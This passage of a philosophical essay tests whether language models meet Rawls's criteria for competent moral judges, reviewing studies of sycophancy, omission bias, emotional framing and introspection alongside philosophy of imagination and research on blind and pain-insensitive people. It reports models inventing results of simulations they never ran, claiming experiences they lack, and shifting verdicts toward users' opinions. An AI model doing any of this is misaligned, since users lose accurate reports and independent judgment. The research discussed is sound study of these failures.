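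Filbry and colleagues found a clear example in a harder version of the protein problem, which has no exact formula and so requires a simulation. Models that had no way to run code did identify the need for a simulation, but some then reported the output of one they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a sound simulation, used the result, and performed as well as the ideal reasoner. The same kind of written working can therefore be accurate in one setting and partly made up in another.

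Examiners can test a stated reason by changing the case so that the reason no longer applies, as in the earlier example where the laundry worker moves to day shifts. If a model first cited his sleep, but still rules for silence after the change and now cites the neighbours, his sleep may not have decided the first verdict. One such case is weak evidence, since a judge can have two sufficient reasons for the same verdict. But if a model regularly keeps its verdicts when the reasons it called decisive no longer apply, those reasons look like justifications it added afterward.

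Rawls's second test is whether a judge looks for reasons and lets them affect her verdicts. He does not require her to explain those verdicts, so a model could pass even if its explanations were unfaithful. A model would fail if its search for reasons did not affect its verdicts, even if it described the search accurately.

### Moving for reasons and not for pressure

An open-minded judge reconsiders when someone offers new evidence or a new reason. She should not reconsider merely because someone is annoyed with her. An experiment has to separate the two, because a real user often supplies both in the same message. Suppose a model has advised the violinist to play only while her housemate is awake or out. Her next message could take four forms:

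| | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **No new reason** | She asks the model to confirm its advice. The advice should stay the same. | She insists that the model is wrong and that she must practise. The advice should stay the same. |
| **Good new reason** | She mentions that he is away until Sunday. The advice should change. | She insists that the model is wrong and adds that he is away until Sunday. The advice should change just as much. |

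Comparing the rows shows how much a reason affects the model's judgment, and comparing the columns shows how much pressure does. All four cells are necessary, because if examiners only applied pressure without reasons, a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. A model that agreed with everyone would look open-minded if they only gave good reasons.

An opinion can itself be evidence. The violinist lives in the house, so her confidence that the sound doesn't carry is some evidence that it doesn't. Researchers who study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not there is good reason to, have often just told the model what the user thinks and counted how often its answer changed. Atwell and colleagues point out that this method counts some reasonable changes as sycophancy.

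To address this, they varied who held the opinion. They gave a model some evidence and asked for the probability of a conclusion, such as that an action was immoral. In a second version, they also told the model that a person with a common first name believed the conclusion, and in a third, that the user did. If the model's estimate shifts more for the user than for a stranger with the same opinion, and nothing suggests that the user knows more, the extra shift is hard to justify.

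The models differed widely. From a baseline of 50 per cent, Claude Haiku 4.5's average shifts would raise its estimate of a conclusion's probability to about 52 per cent when a stranger believed it and 54 when the user did. For GPT-4o mini the figures are 58 and 60, so most of the shift would have happened whoever held the belief. Llama 3.2 3B would fall to 48 per cent when a stranger believed the conclusion but rise to 63 when the user did, which is almost pure sycophancy.

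Atwell and colleagues also found that deferring to the user sometimes brought a model closer to the probability that its own estimates implied. If a model reacts too little to evidence, the user's view can happen to move it to the right answer. They call this being right for the wrong reason, and a test of final answers alone would give the model credit for it.

Training the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent answers reduced the extra movement for the user by about 90 per cent. But the model now moved much further for strangers than before, so its total movement fell by only a third. It had apparently learned to treat users like other people more than it had learned to follow the evidence.

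These experiments fill three of the four cells in the table. Every version that included an opinion also included evidence, so the experiments don't measure the effect of an opinion alone. Atwell and colleagues also put the opinion in the question, whereas a user who dislikes the advice usually objects after the model has given it. The full design, in which the model has already stated a moral verdict and the user argues back, would be closer to the disputes people bring to chatbots.

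Long arguments may cause a different problem. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models playing strategic games at first updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but did so less well as the interaction went on. In several games, the updates also became smaller than they should have been. If the same thing happens in moral conversations, a decisive fact might change a model's judgment less when the violinist mentions it after an hour than when she includes it in her first message.

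### Leaning towards doing nothing

Rawls's fourth test concerns a judge's own predilections, so examiners first have to find out what a model's predilections are. Researchers have measured one of them in some detail: omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by failing to act. People have this bias too, but *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found it to be stronger in models.

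In their first study, Cheung and colleagues compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In moral dilemmas that set consequences against rules, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than people. A second study with 490 people repeated this result and found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not share. Rewording a question could therefore reverse the advice even when the action stayed the same. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, these patterns appeared across models, ways of prompting and types of dilemma.

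Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test in which each of 218 scenarios comes in two versions. In one scenario, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Answering "yes" and then "no" favours killing the deer in both versions, while "no" and then "yes" favours letting it live. Two "no" answers favour inaction and two "yes" answers favour intervening, whatever happens to the deer.

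| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

Larger models leaned less towards inaction than smaller ones from the same family, and this also held for two Qwen models. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely answered "no" to both versions of a scenario but often answered "yes" to both, so it was biased towards "yes". Five more models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, answered "no" to both versions in 6 to 25 per cent of scenarios.

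These rates would be lower for ordinary cases, because Lee and colleagues chose scenarios on which AI personas representing five moral theories disagreed. In a random sample from the whole pool, the original eight models' average fell from about 30 per cent to 17. The test also cannot separate the two biases that Cheung and colleagues found, one toward inaction and one toward answering "no". Inaction is the "no" answer in both versions, so either bias would produce the same result. GPT-4o, the exception to the "no" bias in the earlier study, also had the lowest rate of the five added models. This is weak evidence, from a single model, that some of the apparent preference for inaction is a preference for answering "no". Versions in which doing nothing is sometimes the "yes" answer would separate the two.

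Even a real preference for inaction need not be a mistake. Some people believe on reflection that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and Lee and colleagues say that their measure doesn't imply that acting is better. Rawls asks judges to know their leanings and take them into account, not to have none. If a model that prefers inaction doesn't take this into account, its decision depends on what was already happening. It would let the violinist continue if she already played every morning, but keep the house silent if she had not yet started.

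### Leaning with the speaker's mood

Models may also respond to how the person telling the story feels. Saim and Jiang took first-person accounts of everyday conduct and added an emotion without changing what the person did. In one account, someone buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, and other versions add "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated each act's acceptability from 1 to 7. Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. Ratings from the small model Qwen 3 8B moved most, by 1.21 points up and 1.15 down, while those from GPT-5.1 moved by an average of 0.12 up and 0.24 down.

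Saim and Jiang tested whether emotion could reverse a model's judgment, using sets of four similar claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. They added the same emotion to all four claims and checked whether the model now rated the unreasonable pair above the reasonable one. With a negative emotion, Llama 3.1 8B rated the unreasonable pair higher in 20 per cent of the sets. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the most capable models in the study, did so in only 3 or 4 per cent.

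However, emotion also affected more capable models. Negative emotion narrowed the gap between reasonable and unreasonable claims in 58 per cent of the sets for Gemini 3 Flash, the highest figure for any model. This figure is hard to interpret because chance variation would narrow some of these gaps anyway, but it shows that emotion can have an effect even when there are few reversals.

Some of the influence may be legitimate. Remorse raised the models' ratings and relief lowered them, against the general pattern. Someone who feels remorse about an act probably understands what was wrong with it, and a reasonable judge could consider that when judging the person, though perhaps not when judging the act. Saim and Jiang argue that people's ratings do not shift systematically as the models' do. But they had only four people rate 100 of the situations, and one of the four followed the models'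 pattern, so the comparison remains uncertain.

In the housemates' case, the danger is that a model sides with whoever describes their mood most favourably. A judge should consider the violinist's joy in playing, because it is part of what she stands to lose. But if she only mentioned that she felt cheerful while writing her message, that should not affect who gets the morning.

### Whether models can report and correct their leanings

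A person can learn of their own bias by introspection, by remembering past decisions, or from a friend who has noticed it. A chatbot usually starts each conversation with no memory of its earlier verdicts, so it would have to rely on what it learned about itself in training or on being told about the bias.

Atwell and colleagues tested something close to this kind of self-knowledge. They asked models how many times out of ten they would say that a statement was true, rather than asking for a probability directly. When the question included no outside opinion, these predictions were less consistent with Bayes' rule than direct estimates for five of the six models. GPT-4o mini's typical error rose from about 20 to 42 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 27 to 50. This is indirect evidence of poor introspection, because they did not check the predictions against what the models said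 in ten real attempts. The questionnaire study of 25 models mentioned earlier also reports, in its title, a gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave.

Some results are more encouraging. The models that Filbry and colleagues tested recognised without prompting that the harder protein problem had no exact solution, and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted on this when it could run code. But recognising what a problem requires is easier than recognising one's own limits. Without the code tool, models still invented results, even though they had recognised that there was no exact solution.

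Examiners could test this more directly by asking a model to predict how often it will say "no" to both versions of 50 new scenarios like the one about the deer, and then counting how often it does. The model might predict correctly because it has read that language models lean towards inaction, so examiners could also ask a different model of similar ability to predict the first model's answers. If the first model's prediction were more accurate, this would be some evidence that it knew its own leanings and not only those of models in general.

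Correcting a leaning is a separate ability, and Lee and colleagues tried four ways of prompting it. Asking a model to think step by step, or to state a moral principle before answering, lowered the average rate of double "no" answers. Asking it to give a tentative answer, argue for the opposite and then decide raised the rate. So did asking it to imagine the same situation with the default reversed, although that is almost exactly the check that would reveal the bias. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that commits to an answer early then finds reasons for it.

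The two versions of the deer question help test whether a model's stated reasons determine its answers. A model that applied one principle consistently would have to answer them differently. Lee and colleagues found that some responses included a principle but still said "no" both times. In those cases, the principle cannot have determined both answers, even if it sounded sensible.

The two helpful prompts also increased the number of double "yes" answers, so some models replaced one bias with another. Rawls warned that bias can remain after a judge's most sincere attempt to cancel it, and these results show that an attempt can also overcorrect or make things worse. Examiners could test whether a model does better with specific feedback, as a person might, by telling it how often it had favoured inaction in earlier cases and checking whether it corrects by about the right amount on new ones.

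### Willingness, desire and effort

Rawls words his four tests in increasingly demanding terms. He asks only for a willingness, "if not a desire", to use inductive logic, then for a disposition to find reasons, a desire to have an open mind, and a conscientious effort to allow for bias. A model could meet all four tests if these are stable dispositions, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would read them. Much of Rawls's text fits this reading. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* counts the intellectual virtues among "habits of mind and thought", and describes someone who wants to have an open mind as always willing to reconsider, which an observer can check.

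A disposition need not show in all conditions. People reason worse when they are rushed, but nobody concludes that they don't want to follow the evidence. So a model that revises its beliefs well in reasoning mode and badly without it could still have the disposition, provided it normally has the chance to reason. But if the housemates' chatbot answers immediately, how it would behave in another mode doesn't help them. A disposition also can't depend on too many favourable conditions. If a model is reasonable only in short conversations, with neutral users, and when the answer options have particular labels (which Oh and Demberg found can change moral answers), it means little to say that the model has a disposition to be reasonable.

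The Llama model that learned to defer less to users but more to strangers illustrates the problem. An examiner who saw only its behaviour towards users might have concluded that it had become willing to go by the evidence, but its behaviour towards strangers suggests that it had learned something narrower. If improvements kept disappearing when examiners used a new form of the same temptation, a collection of learned responses would explain the results better than a general willingness to go by the evidence.

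Effort is harder to identify as a disposition, because a model has to apply it where it is needed. Filbry and colleagues saw models recheck a correct answer at great length, which is not a conscientious use of effort. A conscientious judge checks hardest where she is most likely to be biased. Examiners could give a model a tool that shows it the same quarrel with the housemates' roles reversed, without telling it to use the tool. They could then see whether the model used it more often when the user was one of the housemates, and whether it still did so when that user was in a hurry. A model that checked only when told to would have the ability but not the effort that Rawls describes.

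Failures like these would show that a particular model lacked the disposition, but not that desire must be more than a disposition. To show that, a critic would have to find a difference between a judge who feels the desire to be fair and a system that behaves just as steadily without feeling anything. Rawls selected his traits because they help a person come to know things, so the difference would have to affect what the judge and the system notice. If people who felt the desire kept finding considerations that equally steady systems missed, such as an objection that the laundry worker was too embarrassed to state, examiners would have good reason to think that a disposition to reconsider was only part of what Rawls meant by a desire. If no such difference appeared over many varied cases, the critic could still say that the system did not really want to be fair, but this would not be a reason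 to trust its judgment less.

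## Whether an interest can be understood without having been lived

Rawls concedes in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* that nobody can know all human interests directly, so he lets a judge use imagination for the ones she hasn't experienced. But as far as anyone knows, a language model has never enjoyed or lacked any good, so it would have to rely on imagination for every interest.

Whether a judge can understand an interest she has not lived depends on how imagination works, which Rawls does not explain. If imagining someone's tiredness means drawing on one's own, a judge who has never felt tired, or felt anything else, has nothing to draw on. If it means working out how a person is affected from what one knows about people, it is less clear that the judge needs to have had the experience herself. Both accounts have defenders, and studies of people born blind or unable to feel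 pain provide some evidence about which is right.

### Imagining with one's own feelings

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), held that we can form an idea of what other people feel only by imagining what we would feel in their situation. Even when our brother is on the rack, we cannot sense his suffering. We have to imagine ourselves in his place, and our imagination copies "the impressions of our own senses", not his. Smith thought we judge every faculty in other people by our own: "I judge of your sight by my sight, of your ear by my ear". On this view, a judge with no feelings would have nothing to measure other people's feelings by.

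Smith also noticed that this method works badly for bodily needs. People who read about a starving crew can share the sailors' fear and grief, but reading does not make them hungry, so Smith denied that they properly sympathise with the hunger. Lack of sleep seems similar. A well-rested judge who hears about the laundry worker's week may share his worry and frustration without becoming tired herself, although she, unlike a model, can remember being tired.

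In the 1980s the philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed simulation theory, a modern relative of Smith's account, to explain how people work out what others think and feel. On this theory, a judge imagines being in the other person's situation, with that person's beliefs and desires, lets her own mind respond without acting on the response, and attributes that response to the other person. Goldman's favourite example came from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Two men arrive at the airport half an hour late for different flights. One man's flight left on time, while the other's was delayed and left five minutes ago. Nearly everyone says that the man who missed his flight by five minutes will be more upset. Goldman thought it unlikely that they all knew a psychological law to this effect, and more likely that they imagined themselves in each man's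 place.

Simulation theory is less demanding than Rawls's direct experience test, because people who have never missed a flight can still answer the airport question as long as their minds respond as the two men's minds would. On this theory, a model would fall short because nothing in it gets tired or annoyed when someone describes the laundry worker's morning to it, not because it has never worked nights. A defender of models could reply that a network trained to continue human writing does respond to such descriptions much as people do, at least in the text it produces. But simulation theory requires the judge's own mental states to resemble those of the person she imagines, and a network could produce the right words without having such states.

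Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) describes the difficulty of understanding a very different mind. Bats find their way by echoes, and Nagel assumed that a bat has some experience of doing so. He could imagine having webbed arms and catching insects in his mouth, but that was only imagining what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does. His own experience did not give him the materials to imagine what it is like for the bat. Two people are usually similar enough to take up each other's point of view, but a language model seems at least as different from the housemates as Nagel was from the bat.

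Nagel speculated that people might one day find ways to describe experiences to those who cannot have them. We could then tell a person born blind much more about seeing than we can now, particularly about its structure, though he thought any description would leave something out.

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can be similarly unable to understand their own future interests. Someone who has never eaten durian, a strong-smelling fruit, cannot learn its taste from descriptions, and Paul thinks the same is true of what it is like to have a first child. Other parents can report how satisfied they are, but a woman deciding whether to have a child wants to know what it would be like for her. Having the child may also change what she cares about.

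Paul's problem arises for people choosing their own futures. A judge who needs to know what losing sleep is like for the laundry worker has an advantage over them, because the worker has already lost sleep and can tell her. The violinist's interest is closer to Paul's examples. If the violinist has never had an orchestral job, she doesn't know from experience what winning the audition would give her, but nobody would dismiss her claim for that reason.

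### Working it out from general knowledge

The main rival to simulation theory, called "theory theory", holds that people understand one another through general knowledge about minds. For example, they know that people who narrowly miss something they want are usually more upset than people who never came close. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman, in *Why the Child's Theory of Mind Really Is a Theory* (1992), argued that children build up this knowledge and revise it roughly as scientists revise their theories. A person with this knowledge could answer the airport question without imagining herself in anyone's place. People can also learn much of it from others' accounts, so a model could acquire it too.

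Smith described something similar, which he called conditional sympathy. A stranger passes us in the street in deep distress, and we learn that his father has just died. We may be too busy to feel anything, but we still think his grief appropriate, because experience has taught us that such a loss brings such grief, and we know that we would share it if we took the time to picture it. A model has learned the same rule about grief from what people have written, but it presumably would not share the grief however long it pictured the loss, so it lacks conditional sympathy.

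The condition matters less in the ordinary case, where the busy passer-by and the model would reach the same conclusion by the same rule. It could matter more if the stranger had not spoken to his father for twenty years. The passer-by could stop and imagine how she would feel, while the model would have to rely on what other people have written about losing an estranged parent. Their writing might be as good a guide as her imagination, or a better one if her own family had always been close.

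Using one's own feelings to imagine someone else's can also mislead people. In another of Smith's examples, a mother who hears her sick baby moan adds her own terror about the future to her idea of its pain, although the baby feels only its present discomfort. People also pity the dead for being shut out from sunlight and company, as if the dead could miss them. A judge who relied on general knowledge about babies and the dead would be less likely to make these mistakes.

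Adam Smith advised people to look at their conduct as an impartial spectator would. In *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, Tomczak (2023) suggests that AI could supplement this imagined spectator, because developers can train AI on a much wider range of circumstances than one person ever meets. But he doubts that today's machine learning models could fill the role, since he thinks true sympathy requires an understanding of emotions. The simulation theory and its rival differ on whether understanding an emotion requires having had it.

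Many philosophers now think that people use both methods, and Goldman himself came to defend a mixture. Studying ordinary people therefore cannot show whether general knowledge would be enough on its own. Better evidence comes from people who have never had a particular kind of experience, and so cannot draw on it when they imagine someone else having it.

### Judging a pain one has never felt

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) compares patients with a rare condition, being born unable to feel pain, with people who feel pain normally. When the researchers described painful situations in words, the patients understood how painful they were as well as the other group did. They were also about as likely to see pain in people's faces. But when the groups watched video clips of painful events in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted, the patients' ratings of the pain were significantly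 lower and more varied, and the clips upset them less.

The patients' judgments of others' pain were strongly related to their level of emotional empathy, but the other group showed no such relation. *Is pain the price of empathy?* concludes that a person does not necessarily need a normal experience of pain to recognise and feel for the pain of others. Without that experience, however, someone may greatly underestimate others' pain when emotional cues are missing, unless they have enough empathy to compensate.

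A later brain-imaging study by Nicolas Danziger and colleagues provides similar evidence. According to the British Psychological Society, patients with higher empathy scores showed more activity in brain regions that help people take another's perspective while they watched painful clips. People who feel pain normally did not show this relationship. The researchers suggested that the patients used emotional perspective-taking because they could not simulate the sensation. *Pain suffering and the self* cites a similar conclusion about people born without a limb, who seem to understand an injury to that part of someone else's body by inference. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, Marco Loggia, a researcher commenting on Danziger's study, pointed out that most people face versions of this problem, as when a man tries to understand menstrual pain.

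Other researchers have temporarily dulled the pain of ordinary volunteers, with mixed results. The effect reported in *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* suggests that people use their own capacity for pain when they see others in pain. But in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, 45 people received a placebo gel that reduced pain in the right hand. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they reported as much empathy as before for people with injured right hands. These volunteers could all remember pain, so the experiments bear less directly on a judge who has never felt any.

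The patients' difficulty with the silent clips would matter in the housemates' case if the laundry worker never complained. A judge who knew only that someone plays the violin while the worker is in bed might underestimate how much it bothers him, though probably not if the judge had tried to sleep through noise. It is unclear whether a model would have the same difficulty. A text-only model receives every event as a description, and the patients judged descriptions normally. But people often talk about how much common injuries hurt, so the patients may have learned those answers from conversation and might have done worse with descriptions of unfamiliar injuries.

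### Knowing about sight without seeing

Research on blindness has tested larger groups in more detail. In a National Eye Institute summary (2021), Marina Bedny describes a common intuition, going back to the philosopher John Locke, that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding of colour.

Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There’s more to “sparkle” than meets the eye*, asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to rate how similar pairs of verbs are in meaning on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person rated 2,041 pairs over six to eight hours. The blind participants' judgments about visual verbs were indistinguishable from those of the sighted participants, and varied no more from person to person than the sighted participants' did. Both groups distinguished verbs for brief looks, such as "peek", from verbs for long ones,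 such as "stare". They also distinguished verbs for light by brightness and steadiness, separating "blaze" from both "glow" and "flash".

These ratings measure how meanings relate to each other. Someone can know that orange is closer to red than to blue without knowing what orange looks like, so the results fit Nagel's suggestion that structure is the easier part to convey. The results don't show that the blind participants knew what seeing is like, and Bedny and colleagues did not claim they did.

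Earlier studies of colour found more variation. Blind people's similarity judgments reproduce the colour wheel on average, but some individuals' judgments differ widely from it. Bedny and colleagues infer that people can learn about colour without seeing it, but that seeing is a particularly efficient way to learn. In *Contribution of first-person sensory experience to thinking about seeing*, 18 blind and 18 sighted people judged what an observer could find out by looking at someone. Both groups thought that hair colour is easier to make out than eye colour and that a long look from nearby reveals more, but the blind participants' judgments again varied more. The pain-insensitive patients also varied more than their comparison group when rating the silent clips. This variation matters for choosing judges because an individual decides the case, and a good group average doesn't help the housemates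 if their judge is an outlier.

Blind people sometimes know the reasons behind a visual fact better than the fact itself. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which all the sighted participants but only half the blind ones said that bananas are yellow. Yet *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that blind people understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why.

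Hauptman and colleagues tested this kind of understanding in people and in a language model. They asked 19 blind people, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours 60 man-made objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual. Having many colours helps the first object in each pair do its job but is useless or distracting in the second. The table shows how closely the answers agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking. The middle column averages the results for individual participants and the right-hand column compares group averages, so only figures in the same column can be compared.

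| Comparison | Number of colours, all objects | Difference within each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind with sighted | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with blind | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with sighted | 0.50 | 0.23 (not significant) |

GPT-4 had no senses and still gave roughly human answers, so text evidently contains a good deal of information about how things look. The blind participants often explained their answers by what the maker intended, for example that bright colours hold a child's attention. GPT-4 gave similar explanations, but Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it reasoned about makers' intentions or drew on its enormous memory of text. Some of its answers, such as the one for scrapbooking tape, were unlike any person's. It also explained its answer about the manual with "Most I've seen", although it had never seen anything, so a model's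 account of how it knows something deserves little trust.

The same uncertainty applies to interests. A model may have read thousands of night workers' complaints about noise and be able to repeat them. But to appraise an interest that few people have written about, it would need something like the blind participants' understanding of why things are as they are.

People can also know something without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that most blind participants in a study could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Similarly, a judge might be able to explain, if asked, why sleep matters to the laundry worker, but fail to consider it when comparing the claims.

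### What these people have that a model lacks

Nobody in these studies lacked experience altogether. People who cannot feel pain can still be tired, frightened, ashamed or bereaved, and they know what it is to want something to stop. The patients who judged others' pain best seem to have drawn on feelings like these. People born blind can hear and touch, and they can compare a peek with a quick touch or a moment's listening. They also have bodies and live among sighted people who correct them. Landau and Gleitman, whose work Bedny and colleagues describe, asked a blind four-year-old, Kelly, to keep her mother from seeing an object, and Kelly hid it in her pocket. She could test her understanding of sight on someone who could see. A language model, by contrast, learns mostly from text that others have written.

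The studies support the claim that a person can lack any one kind of experience and still understand the interests tied to it, but they do not show that a judge could lack every kind at once. A reader can work out an unknown word in a dictionary from the other words in its definition, but someone who knew none of the words in the dictionary could not. Defenders of the three-trait view can accept every finding about blindness and pain and still hold that a model is like someone who knows none of the words.

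GPT-4's answers about colour are some evidence against the view that understanding requires at least some sensory experience to build on, because a system with none should then have done much worse. But the number of colours on a book cover is a fact about an object, whereas an interest matters to someone, and a judge might need to have had something matter to them to understand that. Comparisons with blind people cannot test this possibility, because things matter to blind people as much as to anyone.

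The dictionary comparison also leaves out where a model's training text comes from. People wrote about night shifts because they had worked them, and what they wrote reflects how bad the shifts were. A model's knowledge therefore depends on other people's lived experience. That knowledge may be enough to judge interests that people describe often and honestly, but it will be less reliable where people have few words for what they feel, or play it down because complaining embarrasses them.

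### Being told about a life and living it

Philosophers of well-being have asked a similar question about a person's own good. According to full-information accounts, what is good for someone is what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant about the lives open to her. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel asked how she could gain this knowledge, whether from accurate reports of each life or by living each one and remembering it.

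Sobel thought that reports would leave out part of what a life is like. But living every life would not fully solve this, because some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives, and a person who remembered many others could not experience them as the people who usually live them do. If the housemates' judge somehow lived a month as the laundry worker and then a month as the violinist, she would practise with a clear memory, which the violinist lacks, of how the practice had affected her sleep. Wiping the judge's memory between the two months would avoid this, but she would then have to recover both sets of memories to compare them, and it is unclear whose point of view she would compare them from.

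Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), argued that what people learn from an experience depends partly on their personalities. An anxious judge and a calm one, for example, might work the same week of night shifts and form very different views of how bad it was. Someone able to appreciate every life from the inside would need to have no particular personality. Rosati doubted that such a being's preferences would have much authority over what is good for a particular person.

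Rosati's doubt about authority may be less of a problem for a Rawlsian judge, who is supposed to be neither of the parties. But her point about personality applies to all human judges, and it weakens the case for treating direct experience as the ideal and imagination as an inferior substitute. A judge who once worked nights knows what night work was like for her, and if she coped easily, she may decide that the laundry worker is complaining too much.

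The housemates' judge also has a much smaller task than someone choosing a whole life. She has to decide whose claim comes first during three weeks of practice, so she needs to compare the two claims. The housemates' reports are incomplete, but she can ask both people the same questions and compare their answers. Having lived both lives would not by itself give her a common scale, because her memories would reflect how well she herself sleeps and how much she likes music. Smith thought that even close sympathy never reproduces the original feeling. He wrote that the feelings of spectator and sufferer "will never be unisons", but that they can be concords, which is enough for society.

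### How strong, why, and how it feels

A judge who wants to understand the laundry worker's interest might need to know how strong it is, why it matters to the worker, or how it feels to him. Sympathetic knowledge as Rawls describes it seems to include all three, but some depend more than others on having lived.

A judge can estimate the strength of an interest from what a person gives up for it and what happens when he goes without. She can ask how long the laundry worker sleeps on days when the violinist practises, whether he has made mistakes at work since the practising began, and whether he has turned down extra shifts from exhaustion. She can ask each housemate to rank the possible arrangements, including some that give each of them only part of what they want. Offers of money would be a poor guide, because someone on a laundry worker's wages might offer little for quiet he badly needs.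 A judge can learn all this without having worked nights, but the studies of pain suggest that an inexperienced judge would misjudge people who show no sign of how much they are losing.

Knowing why an interest matters helps the judge find out what could satisfy it. The violinist refuses a practice mute because she has to hear the tone on which the orchestra will judge her. A judge deaf from birth could understand that players correct their tone by listening to it, much as the blind participants understood what a long look from nearby can reveal. The judge could also see that this reason doesn't apply to all of the violinist's practice. If the violinist still has passages to memorise, she could use a mute for those and work on her tone when he is awake or out. A model could reason in the same way, and would only need to understand the violinist's reason well enough to notice when it stops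 applying.

It is harder to know how an interest feels. The deaf judge does not know what the violinist hears, and if Nagel is right, no description will fully tell her. A model presumably knows neither this nor what the fourth day of bad sleep is like. But the feeling affects the verdict only if it makes the interest stronger or different in kind in a way the judge could not learn from what the person says and does. Someone who has worked nights may know that tiredness builds up so gradually that people stop noticing it, and so she may not believe the laundry worker when he says he is fine. Her experience gives her a real advantage, but any judge can use what she knows once she has explained it.

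Researchers could test whether living an interest teaches anything that a description of it cannot. They could give the same accounts of real night workers to people who have worked nights, people who have not, and models, and ask them all to predict which of several household arrangements each worker would choose and how the worker would rate it after living with it for a month. The accounts would start short, and the researchers would gradually add the workers' answers to more questions. If the people who had worked nights did better at first but lost their lead as the accounts grew fuller, their experience had mainly supplied facts that others could get by asking. If they kept their lead however much the workers said, living an interest would seem to teach something about its importance that people cannot put into words. People who had not worked nights would then share the models' disadvantage,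 and comparing their predictions with the models' would indicate whether having lived some other life reduces it.

The 1951 paper does not settle whether a judge must know how an interest feels. If she had to, few people could judge disputes far outside their own lives, and Rawls expected competent judges to be fairly common. More plausibly, he required some experience of caring about things as a starting point. He never says so, and a defender of the three-trait view would have to explain what that experience contributes. It might make a judge more accurate, which researchers can measure by comparing models with people. Or it might make her care, as R. M. Hare's view implies. He held that nobody can fully understand another person's preference without acquiring a matching one.

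Sometimes the feeling is itself the good that a person wants. Suppose the violinist had no audition and wanted to play in the mornings only because of what playing feels like to her. A judge could not then set the feeling aside, because it would be part of the interest. The judge could still find out how much the violinist would give up to keep playing in the mornings, and whether another time of day would be as good. But a model would have to take the violinist's word for what playing feels like, as would a judge who had been deaf from birth.

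## How accurately models appraise human interests

Rawls's imagination test requires a judge to appraise an interest by what it means to the people who have it. The judge may get this wrong, and researchers can measure how wrong, with those people as the obvious source of the right answer. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, suggests that the moral value of a model's inferences about people's minds probably depends on how accurate the inferences are. In one of her examples, a user complains about their boss, and the model infers that the user wants to resign when they only wanted a new project explained. Similarly, the laundry worker might say "I can't live like this" and mean only that he wants quieter mornings.

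### Turning the imagination test into a score

Suppose the laundry worker rates, from 0 to 100, how bad several arrangements would be for him, such as two hours of practice at noon or a whole day of it every Saturday. A model reads a short description of him and predicts his ratings, and so do several people who have never worked nights. He rates the arrangements again two weeks later, because people rarely give exactly the same answers twice. The average distance between a predictor's answers and his first ratings is that predictor's error, E. The average distance between his own two sets of ratings is E<sub>repeat</sub>. A simple score for the model is then:

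S = (E<sub>outsiders</sub> − E<sub>model</sub>) / (E<sub>outsiders</sub> − E<sub>repeat</sub>)

If outsiders without the experience miss his answers by 20 points on average, the model misses by 14, and his own later answers differ from his first by 8, the model scores (20 − 14)/(20 − 8), or 0.5. A score of 0 means that the model does no better than the outsiders, and a score of 1 means that it predicts his answers as well as his own later answers do. The score is unusable if outsiders already predict him that well, so researchers would need to test interests that outsiders often misjudge.

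He might exaggerate his ratings if he knew that a judge would read them, and someone embarrassed to complain might understate theirs, so researchers should collect ratings when no decision depends on them. The ratings also show only what the interest means to him, not how much it should count against the violinist's.

Existing experiments measure parts of a model's ability to appraise human interests. They differ mostly in who supplied the answers counted as right, which affects whether a high score means a model can recognise feelings, reproduce an average answer, or understand what one person has at stake.

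### Recognising feelings in short stories

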